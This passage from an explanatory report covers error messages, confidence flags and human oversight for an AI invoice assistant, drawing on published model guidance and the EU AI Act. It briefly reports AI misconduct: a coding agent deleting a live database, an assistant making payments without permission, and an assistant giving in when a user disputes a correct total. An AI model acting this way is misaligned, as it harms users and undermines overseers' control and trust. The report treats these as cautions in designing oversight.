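
200 targeted checks: 50 − (30 × 0.8) = 26 errors left

Prompting clerks to check only doubtful outputs gets the same result with a third of the work. At two minutes a check, they would spend under 7 hours instead of 20. Designers should therefore target prompts wherever the system has a useful way to pick out doubtful outputs.

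The possible loss matters as well as the chance of an error. If a two-minute check costs £1 of a clerk's time, it pays for itself when the chance of an error, multiplied by 0.8 and by the loss from missing it, is more than £1:

| Output | Chance that it is wrong | Smallest loss that justifies a check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as doubtful | 30 in 200 (15%) | £8.33 |
| Chosen at random | 50 in 1,000 (5%) | £25 |
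| Not flagged | 20 in 800 (2.5%) | £50 |

A flagged £5 parking receipt may not be worth checking, but a £50,000 invoice is, even if its total doesn't look doubtful. An assistant could therefore prompt the clerk when a total is doubtful, the payment is large, or both.

All of this depends on the quality of the flags. If the assistant can't tell which outputs are doubtful, 200 flagged outputs will contain only about 10 errors. Clerks will catch eight and leave 42, the same as if they had checked 200 outputs at random. They may do worse than with no flags, because a clerk could assume that an unflagged total is correct.

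Clerks also have to act on the flags. If they ignore half of them regardless of the amount, they will catch 12 errors and leave 38, which cancels most of the benefit.

A designer can make flags more useful by basing them on more than the model's confidence. Ordinary software can check whether the items on an invoice add up to the total, whether the total matches the purchase order and whether the supplier is new. These checks will detect some errors that the model made with high confidence.

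The company also needs to check some unflagged outputs. If it checks 500 of them over several months, it should find about 10 errors (500 × 0.025 × 0.8) with the useful flags in the example, and about 20 with useless flags. If it never checks unflagged outputs, it could keep trusting its flags long after a new invoice format has made them useless.

### When the system should stop, ask or hand over

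An error message can help a clerk correct a total before paying, but it is much less useful after the money has gone or a coding agent has deleted a database. For actions like these, designers need to give people control before the mistake happens.

In the *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for an agreed "scope of autonomy" that sets out what the assistant may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The scope could include a spending limit and a list of permitted tools, and it must include a time after which the assistant stops until someone agrees a new scope. If the assistant can't finish a task within these limits, it should ask before going further, even if it expects the user to benefit.

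OpenAI also wants its assistant to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the assistant show the user a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing, and archive the emails instead of deleting them. Other precautions include backing up data and doing a trial run before any irreversible step.

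For invoices, a designer could divide the work like this:

| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| It finds a wrong total before payment | Correct the total and point to what the clerk should check |
| A payment is above the agreed limit or goes to a new bank account | Ask for confirmation and show the invoice beside the payment details |
| It cannot read a total, or two sources disagree | Hand the invoice to a person without filling in a guess |
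| The same fault returns after a supposed fix | Stop processing invoices of that kind and alert the person responsible |
| It finds that it has made a payment without permission | Stop at once, tell a person and list what it has done |

The last row follows OpenAI's instruction that an assistant immediately stop and alert a human if it has acted outside its instructions. The other rows apply the same general approach to invoices.

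OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could lead them to confirm everything automatically, which would defeat the purpose of asking. If an assistant asks a clerk to approve 1,000 payments and only 40 are large or unusual, the clerk may learn from the other 960 to click "yes" without checking. Asking only about the 40 makes each request more likely to get some attention and leaves the clerk enough time to open those invoices.

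If an assistant hands over a payment task with only the message "I couldn't complete this task", the person who takes over won't know which payments it made. A useful message would list the completed payments, the unfinished ones and any that someone can still cancel. The message also has to reach a person with the authority to act, who may not be the clerk using the assistant.

Designers should enforce the most important limits outside the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. An assistant told not to pay more than £5,000 might still do so, but it can't if the payment system refuses the transaction. Replit set a limit of this kind when it separated test databases from live ones.

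### Published guidance and the law

OpenAI's Model Spec says that models should be forthright about their confidence and actions, especially about anything a user might find surprising or consequential. When there is a lot to report, the assistant should start with a summary of the main points and offer a fuller record on request. This supports writing a short error message with a link to the details, and mentioning the VAT as well as the total.

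OpenAI bars its models from telling even white lies to make a user feel better, so an assistant should not say "I will not mix up digits again" if nothing has changed. OpenAI also tells its models not to change a factual answer just to agree with the user, so an assistant should not apologise for a correct total when a clerk disputes it. It could reply, "The last page shows £4,130. Is that the page you are looking at?"

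The Model Spec's examples of refusals often contain a brief "Sorry", sometimes followed by an offer of something else. The same style would also suit a message that admits and corrects an error.

Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and care about their consequences, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. A model that followed this would not produce a grovelling confession like the one after the Replit deletion. But the advice concerns Claude's general attitude, so a designer would still have to decide what a particular message should tell the user to check.

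Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi and colleagues, 2019) includes advice for product designers to make clear how well a system works, make mistakes easy to correct, and scale back the system's help when it is unsure what the user wants. The chapter on errors in Google's *People + AI Guidebook* recommends giving people a way forward after a failure. An error message about an invoice could do this by linking to the right page instead of only apologizing.

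Companies can publish good guidance without their products following it. OpenAI has released tests that measure how closely its models comply with the Model Spec, but these cover only text conversations. It uses separate, internal tests for agentic settings, where a model takes actions. Outsiders therefore can't use the public tests to check whether a model stops and alerts someone when it should. The guidance also changes. The version described here is from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced additional principles for users under 18 that December.

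Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

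These duties do not apply yet because a law in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk requirements (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The Act does not prescribe the wording of error messages. A company might display "Do not rely too heavily on this system" to counter automation bias, but general warnings like this did not make people check more in the experiment by Knor and colleagues. Making people aware of automation bias is therefore a weak goal unless they also have the time and means to check.

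An ordinary invoice assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Freel and colleagues argue that the Act's focus on where people use a system can miss risks from how it presents results. They suggest that regulators also assess whether users see outputs in chronological order and whether past errors remain visible. The proposal is reasonable, but one experiment on image classification is weak evidence for new rules.

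### Testing a message

A company can test whether a message works by randomly assigning clerks to different messages about the same mistake, then planting wrong totals in later invoices. It should block payment of those invoices until the test is over, so that it loses no money if a clerk misses an error.

The test should measure four outcomes together:

- Detection: the share of wrong totals that clerks catch.
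- False alarms: the share of right totals that they reject.
- Time: how long they spend on each invoice, including checks.
- Continued use: whether they still choose the assistant when they are free to work without it.

A log of who opened the invoice would help explain the results. Clerks who open it but miss the error need a better pointer. If clerks never open it, the pointer may be fine but the prompt may be too easy to ignore.

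Some planted errors should match the kind the message described, such as swapped digits, and others should be different, such as a total from the wrong page. A message that names a fault could help clerks find that fault but make them less likely to notice others. The errors should also come at random points in each batch, since a late mistake can lower trust more than an early one.

The proportion of planted errors also affects how clerks check. If half of the totals are wrong, clerks will soon learn to check everything, whatever the message. If only 5% are wrong, they will behave more as they do at work, but each clerk will need to process 200 invoices to come across ten errors. The test should also last at least a few weeks, because clerks who notice a prompt at first may ignore it by the end of the month.

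A small test could easily miss a useful improvement. Suppose a company wants to detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 50%. For an 80% chance of success, it needs about 390 planted errors with each message. That might seem to require only 39 clerks per message, each of whom meets ten errors. But in Yazan's experiment, most people checked either every answer or none, so ten results from one clerk contain much less information than one result from each of ten clerks. If results from the same clerk have a correlation of 0.5, the company needs 5.5 times as many:

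39 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 215 clerks per message

The company should test the assistant's accuracy with each style of message, in case a warmer style adds errors. It should include disputes in which a user challenges a correct total, and count how often the assistant gives in. Ibrahim's results suggest that a general test of knowledge or mathematics could miss this problem.

The following invented results show why the company needs all four measures. Each message appears with 1,000 invoices, 50 of which have wrong totals.

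| Message | Wrong totals caught | Right totals rejected | Time per invoice | Clerks still using the assistant after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 15 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 20 seconds | 85% |
| General warning | 25 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 20 seconds | 65% |
| Correction with a pointer to what to check | 32 of 50 | 12 of 950 | 35 seconds | 82% |

The company would choose the apology if it considered only continued use. Clerks caught more errors with the general warning than with the apology, but they also threw away a fifth of the correct totals, and many stopped using the assistant. With the pointer, almost as many clerks kept using the assistant as with the apology, and they caught 17 more errors, but they spent 15 seconds longer on each invoice, or a little over four hours in total. If a clerk's time costs £30 an hour, each extra error caught costs about £7.35, far less than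 the £180 that the swapped digits would have cost.
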